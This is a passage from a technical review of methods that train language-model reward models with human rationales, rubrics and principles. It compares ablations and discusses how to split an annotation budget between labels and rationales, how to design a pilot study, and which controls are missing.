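The clearest difference is on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Training the language model against EnGRICH improved its performance on IFEval, while training against any of the others made it slightly worse. On creative writing, outcome reward alone accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement.

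### What the ablations imply about the criteria

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The averages below for the reduced versions come from the seven published scores, and the spurious-success rates are for HelpSteer3 validation pairs.

| Version | Qwen3-4B average | Spurious successes | Gemma3-12B average | Spurious successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.22 | 28.09% | 70.32 | 17.14% |
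| No guided revision | 68.26 | 30.48% | 69.29 | 19.92% |
| No process reward | 66.94 | 34.17% | 68.15 | 25.81% |
| Rubric writer frozen after preparation | 66.24 | 33.85% | 66.68 | 23.02% |

Guided revision adds about one point, mostly on RewardBench 2. Without guided revision, EnGRICH does no better than outcome reward on that benchmark with either model. Removing the process reward lowers scores by more than two points and harms the critiques most. The version without process reward still uses rubrics for guided revision, which may be why it scores 1.0 and 0.7 points higher than plain outcome reward.

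Freezing the rubric writer lowers the averages most. With Gemma3-12B, the frozen version scores 66.68, below the 67.44 that outcome reward reaches without rationales. With Qwen3-4B, it scores only 0.3 points above outcome reward. On both models, it scores lower than leaving the critiques on $D_O$ unscored (67.36 and 67.19), so using rubrics from a writer that had learned only from HelpSteer3 on the label-only pairs was worse than using none.

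Freezing the rubric writer changed accuracy little on HelpSteer3 itself. Qwen3-4B scored 77.14 with the frozen writer and 77.06 with the full method, and Gemma3-12B scored 76.98 and 77.71. On the other six benchmarks, freezing lowered the two models' scores by an average of 3.5 and 4.1 points, respectively. A rubric writer that has learned what people notice in an assistant's answers may still write poor criteria for judging a story or a refusal, and a poor rubric can reward the wrong critique.

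Another possible cause is drift, as with the frozen MetaRM. Drift should also have reduced accuracy on HelpSteer3. Accuracy there hardly fell, but the rate of spurious success rose from 28.09% to 33.85% with Qwen3-4B. So drift probably explains part of the loss, or else the reward model learned faulty criteria from poor rubrics on $D_O$ and applied them everywhere. The frozen MetaRM kept more than half of its benefit, but it was tested on two random halves of HelpSteer3, so no criterion had to carry over to a new subject.

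The ablation suggests that criteria learned from one dataset don't carry over well by themselves. They became useful on other pairs only after the rubric writer had also trained on those pairs' labels. This makes it hard to know how much of the final rubrics still comes from the annotators, since the writer can also learn from labels that shorter responses win. Qwen3.7-Max, which wrote the reference rubrics, may have added criteria of its own. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether the points in the final rubrics were true, but a point can be true without being anyone's reason for choosing a response. They also ran a more direct test by repeating the training with fewer human rationales or none.

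### Turning comments into yes-or-no principles

EnGRICH's rubric points are about particular responses, so the rubric writer has to produce new ones for every pair. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extracted criteria general enough to reuse word for word. They turned the longer HelpSteer3 comments on individual responses into principles that a response either satisfies or doesn't. A comment about the wrong unit in the sunlight answer might become "accuracy of information: no".

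DeepSeek-V3 extracted about 1.2 million principles and had to quote a supporting passage from the comment for each. The team discarded principles whose quotations didn't match the comment and those that a response only partly satisfied. They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had given a similar one. About 100,000 remained, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. These use 1,414 different wordings, more than half of which are a single word, such as "clarity". When three volunteers checked 126 of the extractions, the majority agreed with 88.9% of them, although their agreement with one another was only moderate (a kappa of 0.447).

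The strict consensus rule discarded data but produced a more accurate reward model. A looser definition of "similar" almost tripled the number of principles, to 95,000, but lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 76.3% to 72.3%. An even stricter definition left 11,000 principles and lowered accuracy to 73.7%.

The reward model reads a prompt, one response and one principle, and its reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

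where the probabilities are those of its next word. The researchers compared it with a Bradley-Terry model that they had trained on similar data, with the same prompts and responses.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Principles, chosen for each category | 83.6 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| Principles, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 70.9 |

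In the hard comparisons, the worse response has the more elaborate style. The model trained on principles scored 16 points higher on these and slightly lower on the easy ones, as one would expect if it relied less on style. This is good evidence that explicit criteria can make a model rely less on the kind of shortcut it can learn from labels.

But part of the gain depends on someone choosing the right principle for each category of test question. With a single principle throughout, the lead over Bradley-Terry on JudgeBench shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.0. The researchers used "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions even though it doesn't describe them, so they may have chosen principles partly by how well those principles scored.

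This is a serious limitation for mixed data. A label-only pair comes with no principle, so the method can't train on it until somebody decides which quality mattered. EnGRICH's rubric writer tries to identify that quality for every pair. RLBFF avoids the problem by training only on responses with comments.

Training Qwen3-32B with a reasoning version of the reward model raised its score on Arena-Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 for training with the Bradley-Terry model. But the reasoning version uses about a hundred times as much computation on each judgment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles.

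### Learning rubrics from labels alone

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which uses no human rationales. A rubric writer reads only the prompt and lists criteria for a good response, and a judge applies them to the two responses. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks whether a thumb war is violent. The first criterion is that the response must address thumb wars directly, so the judge rejects a response about armed conflict. Of two other reward models, one preferred that response and the other gave a confused answer with no decision.

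Training alternates between the two parts. The judge first learns to reach the labelled verdict with the rubric writer held fixed, and then the rubric writer learns to produce rubrics that lead the fixed judge to that verdict. Xu and colleagues point out that this resembles expectation-maximisation, with the rubric as the hidden variable. The earlier limit also applies here, because the label can't distinguish between two rubrics that predict it equally well. Because the rubric is written before the responses are seen, the writer can't favour brevity only when the short response is better. But it could still learn to favour short answers to factual questions if short answers usually win.

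Both parts of Rubric-ARM first imitate rubrics and judgments written by other language models, so the method doesn't start from labels alone. Qwen3-8B, prompted to write rubrics and then judge without further training, averaged 58.9 over ten test scores. Rubric-RM, which has the same two parts but learns only by imitation, reached 70.1, and Rubric-ARM reached 74.8. Imitation thus accounts for about 70% of the total gain, and reinforcement learning from labels for the rest.

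The order of training also matters. The rubric writer's only feedback is whether the judge gets the verdict right, so a weak judge makes that feedback noisy. When Xu and colleagues trained the rubric writer first, the average fell to 72.4. Most of the loss came from one category, RewardBench 2's precise instructions, where the score dropped from 41.9 to 24.4.

Training with Rubric-ARM as the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on tests of instruction following and general preference from 46.8 to 55.4, while training with the reward model RM-R1 raised it to 52.3. Unlike EnGRICH, Rubric-ARM needs both of its parts to score a response. It is still fairly fast because its rubrics and judgments are short. It takes 33.5 seconds for 100 examples, compared with 105 for Rubric-RM.

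The three methods produce quite different criteria, as the sunlight pair illustrates.

| | EnGRICH | RLBFF | Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the criteria | Human rationales, then labels | Human comments | Machine-written rubrics, then labels |
| Possible criterion | "Response B: gives the speed of light per hour instead of per second." | "Accuracy of information" | "The response must give correct figures." |
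| Trains on label-only pairs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Needed in use | The reward model | The reward model and a chosen principle | The rubric writer and the judge |

A general criterion such as accuracy applies to many prompts, but the reward model still has to find the error. EnGRICH's point identifies the error, which makes a critique much easier to check, but the point is useless for any other pair. The rubric writer's skill at finding such points has to carry over instead, and the frozen version suggests that this skill is harder to transfer than a general principle.

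Rubric-ARM's gains show that useful criteria don't require human rationales, but they don't show whether human rationales would improve the criteria. Published scores can't be used to find out, because the test procedures differ too much. On HelpSteer3, Xu and colleagues report 61.8 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, while Li and colleagues report 72.07 for the smaller untrained Qwen3-4B. A fairer comparison would prepare EnGRICH's rubric writer once on human-derived rubrics and once on the same number of machine-written rubrics for the same pairs, and keep the rest of the training unchanged.

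## How many rationales are enough, and which pairs should get them?

A developer deciding when to stop paying for rationales would ideally consult a curve showing how much a reward model improves with each additional batch. The most direct evidence comes from EnGRICH.

### Coverage from zero to 20%

Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 preference pairs and their labels in every run, but varied how many HelpSteer3 rationales EnGRICH could use: none, 3,000 (5% of pairs), 6,000 (10%) or 12,000 (20%). Pairs that lost their rationale joined the label-only set. Li and colleagues report that benchmark accuracy, critique quality and rubric quality all rose consistently with the number of rationales, with gains even at the smaller sizes. With all 12,000, Qwen3-4B reached its main result, an average of 69.22 over seven benchmarks.

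The largest number tested was the best, and the experiment doesn't locate a point where further rationales stop helping. When setting a budget, how much each increase helps matters as much as whether it helps. The last two increases, from 3,000 to 6,000 and from 6,000 to 12,000, are both doublings. If they bring about the same gain, each rationale added in the last step contributes half as much, on average, as one added in the step before. If the last step gains twice as much, improvement is still proportional to the number of rationales added.

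Telling these shapes apart would take precise measurements. Judging by the sizes of the seven benchmarks, the choice of test questions alone gives the average a standard error of roughly half a point. Comparing models on the same questions cancels some of this error, but each setting appears to be a single run, so differences between runs add more error. The consistent rise is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because four scores would come out in ascending order one time in 24 even if rationales had no effect. The critiques and rubrics improved too, which adds some support, but these measurements come from the same runs.

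The subsets were also nested, so the 12,000 rationales included the 6,000, which included the 3,000. Nesting avoids noise from swapping one set of pairs for another, but an unusually good or bad first 3,000 would also affect the results for the larger subsets.

Without rationales, EnGRICH still has its rubric writer and checker. Neither receives any preparation, but the rubric writer learns from labels during the main training. The effect of the rationales should therefore be measured against EnGRICH without rationales, rather than against ordinary outcome reward, which averaged 65.93. EnGRICH with 12,000 rationales scored 3.29 points higher than ordinary outcome reward, but that difference also includes the effect of everything else EnGRICH does.

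The checker was accurate at every size and improved only marginally with more rationales. Li and colleagues suggest that the base model might work as the checker without training. If so, the model can already check whether a critique makes a given point, and a developer who buys rationales for EnGRICH is mostly buying examples of which points matter in a comparison.

Their measure of rubric quality favors short rubrics, however. GPT-5.5 checked rubrics for 200 questions, half from HelpSteer3 and half from RM-Bench, and a rubric counted as correct only if every point in it was true. If each point independently has a 90% chance of being true, a rubric with one point passes 90% of the time and a rubric with five points 59%. The measure also ignores omissions, so a rubric writer could improve its score just by writing less.

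### Coverage above 20%

In one RM-NLHF comparison at higher coverage, Wang and colleagues found that MetaRM with half of the HelpSteer3 rationales did about as well as human rationales on every pair, so the other 18,000 or so added very little. They might have helped more on new subjects.

Older work on text classification supports the same conclusion, since 25% coverage was enough for the classifiers of Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues. But those classifiers only had to learn to mark sentences, which is easier than explaining a preference.

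These results are compatible with additional rationales helping less somewhere above 12,000, at least on pairs like those in HelpSteer3. But the methods and models differ too much to combine the results into one curve.

Coverage may also be the wrong quantity to carry over to a new project. At 20% coverage, a dataset of 60,000 pairs has 12,000 rationales and one of 5,000 pairs has 1,000. MetaRM and EnGRICH's rubric writer both have to learn from the annotated pairs before they can help with the others, so the number and variety of rationales probably affect them more than the percentage does. The percentage still determines how much of the reward model's training depends on predicted scores.

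### Splitting a budget between labels and rationales

Let $n$ be the number of labelled pairs and $m$ the number that also have a rationale. A label costs $c_{\text{label}}$, and adding a rationale to a labelled pair costs a further $c_{\text{rationale}}$. The budget is then

$$B = n\, c_{\text{label}} + m\, c_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad m \le n$$

Write $V(n, m)$ for the quality of the resulting reward model, measured in any way the developer chooses. Suppose the last dollar spent on labels raised $V$ by more than the last dollar spent on rationales. Moving a dollar from rationales to labels would then improve the model at no extra cost. At the best split no such move exists, so

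$$\frac{1}{c_{\text{label}}} \frac{\partial V}{\partial n} = \frac{1}{c_{\text{rationale}}} \frac{\partial V}{\partial m}$$

There are two exceptions. If the first rationale helps less per dollar than another label, the developer should buy no rationales. If rationales still help more per dollar than labels when every pair has one, she has reached the limit $m = n$ and should buy a rationale with every label.

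To use the rule, we need a form for $V$. A convenient assumption is that each doubling of the labels adds $a$ points and each doubling of the rationales adds $b$ points:

$$V(n, m) = a \log_2 n + b \log_2 m + \text{constant}$$

The derivatives are proportional to $a/n$ and $b/m$, so the rule becomes

$$\frac{m\, c_{\text{rationale}}}{n\, c_{\text{label}}} = \frac{b}{a}$$

The developer should divide the money between labels and rationales in proportion to the gain from doubling each. If doubling the labels adds 1 point and doubling the rationales adds half a point, two thirds of the money should go to labels. The table shows the result for a budget of \$60,000 and a label price of \$2. All these figures are hypothetical.

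| Added price of a rationale | Labels | Rationales | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| \$2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| \$8 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 12.5% |

We can check the last row by considering how to spend another \$1,000. It would buy either 500 labels, a 2.5% increase that would add 0.036 points, or 125 rationales, a 5% increase that would add 0.035 points. The two gains are nearly equal, as they should be.

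The best coverage thus depends heavily on how much time a rationale takes relative to a label. The earlier rough estimate was that a short reason adds about half the time of a label, which corresponds to the first row. In that case, 20% coverage would be best only if doubling the rationales helped a tenth as much as doubling the labels. If a rationale took four times as long as a label, 20% would be best when doubling the rationales helped 80% as much.

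The logarithm goes to minus infinity at zero rationales, so it's only useful between sizes that somebody has tested. The rule also ignores the fixed costs of writing guidelines, training annotators and setting up a judge or a rubric writer, which all come before the first rationale is of any use. A developer should therefore compare the best split with buying no rationales, as well as with nearby splits.

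Many developers already have their labels, so $n$ is fixed and the whole budget can go to rationales. They then have to decide how much another point of quality is worth. With $b = 0.5$ and a price of \$1 per rationale, going from 3,000 to 6,000 rationales costs \$6,000 per point, and going from 12,000 to 24,000 costs \$24,000 per point.

The choice of $V$ can change the answer completely. Labels improve accuracy, but in the R-Align experiments, outcome reward could raise the rate of spurious success. If a developer needs sound critiques, for example because people will read them, more labels may not help or may do harm, and nearly all the extra money should go to rationales.

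### What one experiment implies about the price

Two results in the EnGRICH paper seem to give a real exchange rate. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the rationale-consistency reward on the 12,000 annotated pairs alone. It averaged 65.86. With outcome reward on the labels of all 60,000 pairs, it averaged 65.93. If we treat these scores as equal, the two datasets are worth the same, and they would also cost the same if

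$$12{,}000\,(c_{\text{label}} + c_{\text{rationale}}) = 60{,}000\, c_{\text{label}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_{\text{rationale}} = 4\, c_{\text{label}}$$

On this reading, rationales are worth buying if each costs less than four times the price of a label. If a short rationale adds half the cost of a label, the annotated set would cost as much as 18,000 labels, a saving of 70%.

The comparison can't show how much the rationales contributed, mainly because it lacks a run with outcome reward on the same 12,000 pairs. Qwen3-4B averaged 62.91 before training, and training on the annotated set added 2.95 points. If labels alone had reached 65.4 on those pairs, the rationales would have added less than half a point. This is quite possible, because HelpSteer3 labels combine three judgments from screened annotators and may be more useful than the average label in the mixture.

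The datasets also differ in source and subject. The 60,000 pairs include the 12,000 annotated ones, so the comparison is between adding 12,000 rationales and adding 48,000 labels from ten other sources. Those sources cover safety, mathematics and creative writing more fully than HelpSteer3 does. The average scores are almost equal, but this difference in coverage affects the results on individual benchmarks. The model trained with rationales scored 1.91 points lower on RewardBench 2, which includes safety and mathematics, and 1.94 points higher on HREF, which tests instruction following.

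The rationales might have done better with equal training time. Each run made a single pass over its data in batches of 64 pairs, so outcome reward had 937 updates and the rationale-consistency reward had fewer than 190. But the larger Gemma3-12B scored 0.84 points lower with the rationales than with all the labels. For that model, the break-even point would be below four labels, but we can't say how far below without its scores with fewer labels.

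The number of labels that one rationale can replace depends heavily on that missing label curve. In the full EnGRICH result, Li and colleagues gained 3.29 points over outcome reward by adding 12,000 rationales and the rest of their method to the same 60,000 labels. Getting the same gain from labels alone would take about 128,000 more labels, or 11 for each rationale, if each doubling of the labels added 2 points. If each doubling added only 1 point, it would take about 527,000 more, or 44 for each rationale. Both ratios are upper limits on what the rationales were worth, because the rest of the method contributed some of the gain.

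### Pairs where a rationale adds something

These calculations give every rationale the same average value, but a rationale is much more useful for some pairs than for others. Pairs on which the reward model is uncertain may be a poor choice for rationales, even though they are usually the most useful ones to label.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from differences in reward within a group of outputs. Let $p$ be the share of outputs with the correct verdict. Among those outputs, let $\bar{q}$ be the mean quality of the critiques and $v$ the variance of their quality. If a correct verdict earns $1 + \lambda q$ and a wrong one earns 0, the variance of the rewards is

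$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = p(1-p)\,(1 + \lambda \bar{q})^2 + p\, \lambda^2 v$$

Without a rationale, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which reflects the contrast between right and wrong verdicts. The first term is a somewhat larger version of this. The second term reflects the contrast between good and bad critiques that reach the correct verdict, and it is present only when the critiques are scored. Li and colleagues derive the special case in which every verdict is correct, so the first term is zero. The table shows examples with eight outputs and $\lambda = 0.5$.

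| Correct verdicts | Sound critiques among them | Variance from the label, $p(1-p)$ | Added contrast between critiques, $p\lambda^2 v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 4 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 of 8 | 2 | 0.234 | 0.038 |
| 8 of 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is most uncertain about the first pair, but the label alone is enough there. A rationale would help most on the third pair, even though that pair would seem to need no more work if one checked only the verdicts.

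Pairs with unanimous verdicts are common. For their DPO baseline, Li and colleagues sampled eight outputs per pair from the untrained model and kept the pairs with at least one correct and one wrong verdict, both in a valid format. Only 24,729 of 60,000 pairs qualified with Qwen3-4B, and 18,900 of 59,835 with Gemma3-12B. On most of the other pairs, the label would not distinguish between the sampled outputs at the start of training. Many of these unanimous verdicts must be correct, given how accurate the models are. In the RM-NLHF tests, Wang and colleagues found that 26% to 44% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, so pairs like the third one should be common.

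Nobody can calculate $v$ before seeing the rationale. However, a developer could have a language model name the main reason in each critique with a correct verdict, then choose pairs where those reasons differ. If three critiques of the sunlight pair cite A's brevity and two cite B's wrong unit, the annotator's reason will distinguish the two groups. A MetaRM trained on a first batch could also predict scores, but it would be least reliable on the unfamiliar pairs where a rationale might help most.

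This approach misses pairs on which the model always gives the same bad reason, as in the fourth row. A human rationale creates no contrast within such a group, because every critique scores 0. The rationale could still teach a rubric writer something that the reward model's critiques never mention. Similarly, when every verdict is wrong, EnGRICH can use a rubric to guide a second attempt. Some of the budget should therefore go to pairs chosen at random.

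### Disagreement and unfamiliar subjects

Disagreement among annotators is another possible signal, and it requires no extra labelling when several people have already labelled each pair. A split might mean that one person noticed an error the others missed, in which case a reason is very valuable. It might also mean that people have different tastes, and then a single rationale would present one person's taste as the deciding quality. A developer who selects split pairs should collect a reason from each side and discard the pairs where both sides make a fair case. HelpSteer3 can't be used to test how well this works, because NVIDIA removed the pairs with the widest disagreement.

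The subject of a pair may matter more than either signal. Li and colleagues' 12,000 annotated pairs consist of 5,816 general ones, 2,717 on code, 1,931 in languages other than English and 1,536 on science and mathematics. Another 18,000 pairs, 30% of the mixture, come from datasets on safety, instruction following and creative writing, and none of them has a human rationale, though HelpSteer3's general pairs may include some writing and instruction-following tasks. The losses outside HelpSteer3 with a frozen rubric writer suggest that the missing rationales hurt performance.

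The marginal rule also applies to subjects. Let $w_d$ be the importance of subject $d$, $b_d$ the gain from doubling its rationales and $c_d$ the price of one. If rationales on one subject don't help with others, the best numbers satisfy

$$m_d \;\propto\; \frac{w_d\, b_d}{c_d}$$

If gains and prices are the same for every subject, rationales should be allocated in proportion to each subject's importance. Safety makes up 10% of the pairs in the EnGRICH mixture, so if importance is proportional to the number of pairs, it would get 1,200 of the 12,000 rationales instead of none. Rationales on code might cost more because they need experts, which is a reason to collect fewer of them, but a larger gain per doubling could offset the price. The developer can spread rationales less evenly where reasons carry over well from one subject to another.

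Whichever criterion a researcher uses, she should choose the pairs herself, based on their content, labels and model outputs. If annotators choose, they might skip pairs whose reasons are hard to put into words.

### What happened when researchers targeted labels

Choosing pairs carefully can save a lot of human labour, though researchers have shown this for labels rather than reasons. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a preference dataset and people correct its mistakes. Their procedure trains a scalar reward model on the machine labels and ranks the pairs by how well the model's scores match each label. Where the scores strongly contradict a label, the procedure flips it without asking anyone. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking. A new reward model then trains on the human labels and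 the machine labels that seem most reliable, and the cycle repeats.

With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, human labels on 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues report that each human label brought 15.9 times the improvement of a randomly selected one on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times on TL;DR. Finally, they used the reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained language models on the results. These language models did slightly better than ones trained only on human labels, with win rates of 58.1% against 55.7% on HH-RLHF and 62.3% against 60.2% on TL;DR.

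An ablation shows that selection accounts for only part of this. The full procedure also repeats each human label several times in the training data and leaves out machine labels that look doubtful. The table gives accuracy with and without these two steps. Each round adds human labels for about 1% of the whole dataset.

| Round | HH-RLHF, full | HH-RLHF, without | TL;DR, full | TL;DR, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
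| 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| 1 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 74.4 |
| 2 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 80.7 | 75.3 |
| 3 | 84.7 | 75.3 | 82.5 | 74.9 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 74.7 |
| 5 | 87.7 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 76.0 |

Without repetition and cleaning, five rounds of targeted labels had almost no effect, apparently because machine labels, a quarter of them wrong, far outnumbered the good annotations. The same could happen to human rationales when label-only pairs greatly outnumber them, so a developer might repeat the annotated pairs too. In Xu and colleagues' tests, repeating each human label four times worked better overall than using it once or eight times. They recommend starting with more repetition and reducing it as human labels accumulate.

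The table also shows diminishing returns. On TL;DR, the first round added 3.4 points and the fifth added 0.4. Collecting the human labels in rounds was up to 4.2 points better than collecting them all at once, because each new reward model helped choose the next pairs. Very small rounds brought no clear benefit, and Xu and colleagues suggest two batches or a similarly small number.

We can't use the 6% to 7% figure to estimate how many rationales a project needs. The RLTHF experiments started from machine labels with many errors, and a person could fix each error by choosing the other response. In mixed preference data, the labels usually come from people already, and a reward model's disagreement with a label doesn't show that a rationale is missing. It could mean that the label is wrong or that the model lacks the criterion the annotator used. A rationale would distinguish the two, so pairs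 where the model disagrees with the label are reasonable candidates for a trial, but this is an inference from work on labels rather than rationales.

### A pilot study for a new project

Since published results give neither a reliable price nor a full curve, a developer would have to estimate both on her own data. A pilot with 2,000 rationales could go as follows:

1. Set aside about 2,000 test pairs in the proportions expected in use, and collect human rationales for some of them. Measure accuracy on all of the test pairs and critique quality on the ones with rationales.
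2. Randomly assign annotators to label pairs with or without giving a reason. Record the time and the accuracy of the labels, which gives $c_{\text{label}}$ and $c_{\text{rationale}}$ and shows whether asking for a reason improves the label.
3. Draw 2,000 training pairs at random within each subject and collect a rationale for each, from many different annotators.
4. Train reward models with 0, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of the rationales, keeping the labels and the number of updates fixed. Repeat each setting at least three times, with different random subsets.
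5. Train further models with a half and a quarter of the labels and a fixed number of rationales, to estimate what a doubling of the labels buys.
6. Calculate the split from the two gains per doubling, and spend only part of the remaining budget on it.
7. Choose half of the next batch at random and the other half by a rule, such as differing reasons behind correct verdicts. Add each half to the pilot data separately, and compare the resulting models.

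Using many annotators matters because each person has their own way of explaining a choice. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compares annotators who explained their labels in the VariErr dataset. One wrote long explanations tied to the context, while another wrote short phrases such as "irrelevant" or "paraphrases". If only two or three people explained the pilot pairs, a reward model could learn their habits, which might make the curve flatten early.

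The repeated runs in the fourth step make the estimate precise enough to use. Suppose repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of half a point. With three runs at each of the four nonzero sizes, the standard error of the gain per doubling is about 0.13 points, so a true gain of 0.5 would be clearly visible. With one run per size, the standard error would be 0.22, and a gain of 0.5 could easily be measured as 0.1 or 0.9. The choice of test pairs also adds error. If only one of two models is right on 10% of 2,000 test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a developer who expects small gains needs a larger test set or several benchmarks.

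The fourth and fifth steps require at least 21 training runs, which may cost more than the rationales. A smaller reward model would make the pilot cheaper, but it might benefit more or less from rationales than the intended model. For instance, imitating human critiques lowered Qwen3-4B's average and raised Gemma3-12B's. It would be safer to repeat the settings with 0 and 2,000 rationales on the model the developer intends to use.

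Going from 2,000 rationales to 12,000 takes about two and a half doublings, and the gain per doubling may not stay the same over that range. The developer can buy the rationales one doubling at a time and retrain after each. If 4,000 rationales improve the model by much less than the pilot predicted, she should first check whether the new pairs cover the subjects where the model still gives bad reasons, because gains can level off on familiar subjects long before they do on new ones.

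## Do the gains come from the human reasons?

EnGRICH and RM-NLHF, which use human rationales, both beat outcome reward in their developers' tests. But both also used a stronger language model and gave the reward model a training signal on pairs where outcome reward gives none. Either change might have helped without any human reasons. A separate problem is that the usual measures of critique quality test whether critiques resemble the kind of human text used in training.

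### What the stronger models may have contributed

EnGRICH's reward model never trains directly on annotators' sentences. Qwen3.7-Max turns the human rationales into reference rubrics and also produces the marks the checker learns from. Suppose the annotator of the sunlight pair had written only "B contains a mistake." If Qwen3.7-Max read the responses along with her rationale, it could find the mistake and write a rubric point about the wrong unit. The point would seem to come from her, although Qwen3.7-Max had identified the mistake. Some of EnGRICH's gain could therefore be distillation from Qwen3.7-Max.

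Another model may also have processed the rationales earlier. Li and colleagues say they built the rubrics from "human-derived keypoints" and took their supervision from the data released with RM-NLHF. The researchers also supplied some criteria by instructing the rubric writer to include factual, mathematical and safety errors, and to consider style and creativity when they are central to the task. Even an untrained rubric writer gets these instructions. The checker is a smaller concern, since more human rationales barely improved it.

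Distillation is a less likely explanation for the gains in RM-NLHF, because GPT-5 mini compares each critique with the human rationale and the reward model learns only whether the critique passed. GPT-5 mini judged the hand-labelled critiques well only when it had a human rationale for comparison, so its judgment alone would apparently have been a poor training signal. This is probably the best evidence that the human text matters.

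This evidence isn't conclusive, though. Without the human rationale, the cheaper GPT-4o mini judged only 13 of the 49 critiques correctly, far fewer than expected by chance. Reversing all its answers would have given 36, as many as it got with the rationale. It probably erred mostly in one direction, for instance by accepting nearly every critique, so a stricter threshold might have closed some of the gap. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether a reference written by a stronger model would have helped the judges as much as a human one.

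R-Align comes close to testing that. Gemini 3 Pro wrote its references, using human comments for HelpSteer3 and only the label for every other dataset. Compared with outcome reward, R-Align lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's spurious-success rate from 29.0% to 14.6% on RewardBench 2 and from 45.7% to 26.9% on PPE-Preference, another human-preference benchmark. Language models trained against it also improved more. A strong model's explanations can evidently supply much of the benefit, although part of the training data did have human comments.

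### Three missing controls

Three controls would help separate the human reasons from everything else. Neither the EnGRICH paper nor the RM-NLHF paper reports any of them.

| Control | What it removes | Result that would favour the human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The same teacher writes rubrics or references from the pair and label alone | Everything the annotators wrote | Clearly worse than the full method |
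| Each annotated pair gets a rationale from a random pair | Any link between the reason and the pair | No better than outcome reward |
| Each annotated pair gets a rationale from a similar pair on the same subject, with the same side winning | The details of the pair, but not the general standards | Worse than the full method, better than random rationales |

The first control matters most to a developer, who could replace the annotators with the teacher if the results were equally good. The last control would show what kind of information helps. If rationales from similar pairs worked almost as well as the right ones, the reward model would mainly be learning general standards, such as a preference for accuracy in science answers, and annotators wouldn't need to explain many individual pairs.

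With random rationales, a critique of the sunlight pair might have to match a reason about gloves on a packing list, and it would almost always fail. RM-NLHF would then give hardly any bonuses and turn into ordinary outcome reward. A fairer test would shuffle the real bonuses among the critiques with correct verdicts on the same pair. The number of bonuses would stay the same, but they would no longer favour the better critiques.

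This version is worth running because Wang and colleagues note that even spurious rewards sometimes work with Qwen2.5 models, and both of their main reward models descend from that family. They chose recent benchmarks to reduce the risk that the models had already seen the test data. That makes a spurious gain less likely but doesn't measure how much of the gain is spurious.

The run closest to a control in EnGRICH removes the human rationales, but it also removes the teacher. The invented averages below show why this run can't establish whether the gains come from the human rationales.

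| | No human rationales | 12,000 human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger teacher | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| Stronger teacher | 68.5 | 69.2 |

Li and colleagues ran only the top-left and bottom-right settings. In this example, they would see a gain of 2.7 points, although human rationales add just 0.7 when the teacher is already used. The intermediate coverage levels don't separate the two effects either, because each extra rationale also brings an extra rubric from the teacher. The base model could fill the top-right cell by splitting the human rationales into rubric points, a fairly easy task. For the bottom-left cell, Qwen3.7-Max would write 12,000 rubrics without seeing the rationales.

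Just and colleagues found that shuffling rationales ruined training in their DPO experiments. But a language model had written those rationales, so the result shows only that reasons have to match their preference pairs. In an appendix to the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues say that human critiques "may not be necessary" and leave the question to further research.

### Scoring critiques against the texts they learned from

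With Gemma3-12B, EnGRICH's spurious-success rate on HelpSteer3 validation pairs, the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques, was 17.14%, compared with 25.81% without the process reward. For about 960 correct verdicts, that is roughly 165 flawed critiques instead of 250, a difference too large for the choice of test pairs to explain.

But "flawed" here means only that GPT-5.5 found too little overlap with the human rationale. The human rationales used in training and testing both come from HelpSteer3, and their writers followed the same guidelines. A lower rate therefore shows that the critiques became more like HelpSteer3 rationales, which makes them sounder only to the extent that those rationales are complete and correct.

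Changing the judge doesn't solve this. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues used both a Qwen3 model and DeepSeek-R1 to measure how many human reasons various models recovered, and the two sets of scores were almost identical ($R^2 = 0.983$). This is good evidence that the matching is reliable, but both judges used the same human references, so any fault in those references would affect both sets of scores.

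In one comparison that does favour EnGRICH, Li and colleagues found a lower rate of spurious success with it than with RM-NLHF. The test reuses RM-NLHF's scoring instructions, and RM-NLHF trains its reward model on almost exactly this score, so EnGRICH's gain can't come just from training on the test's own formula.

R-Align is more circular because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, judged the critiques, and was one of the models tested. The table gives spurious-success rates for Gemini 3 Pro and three other strong models.

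| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
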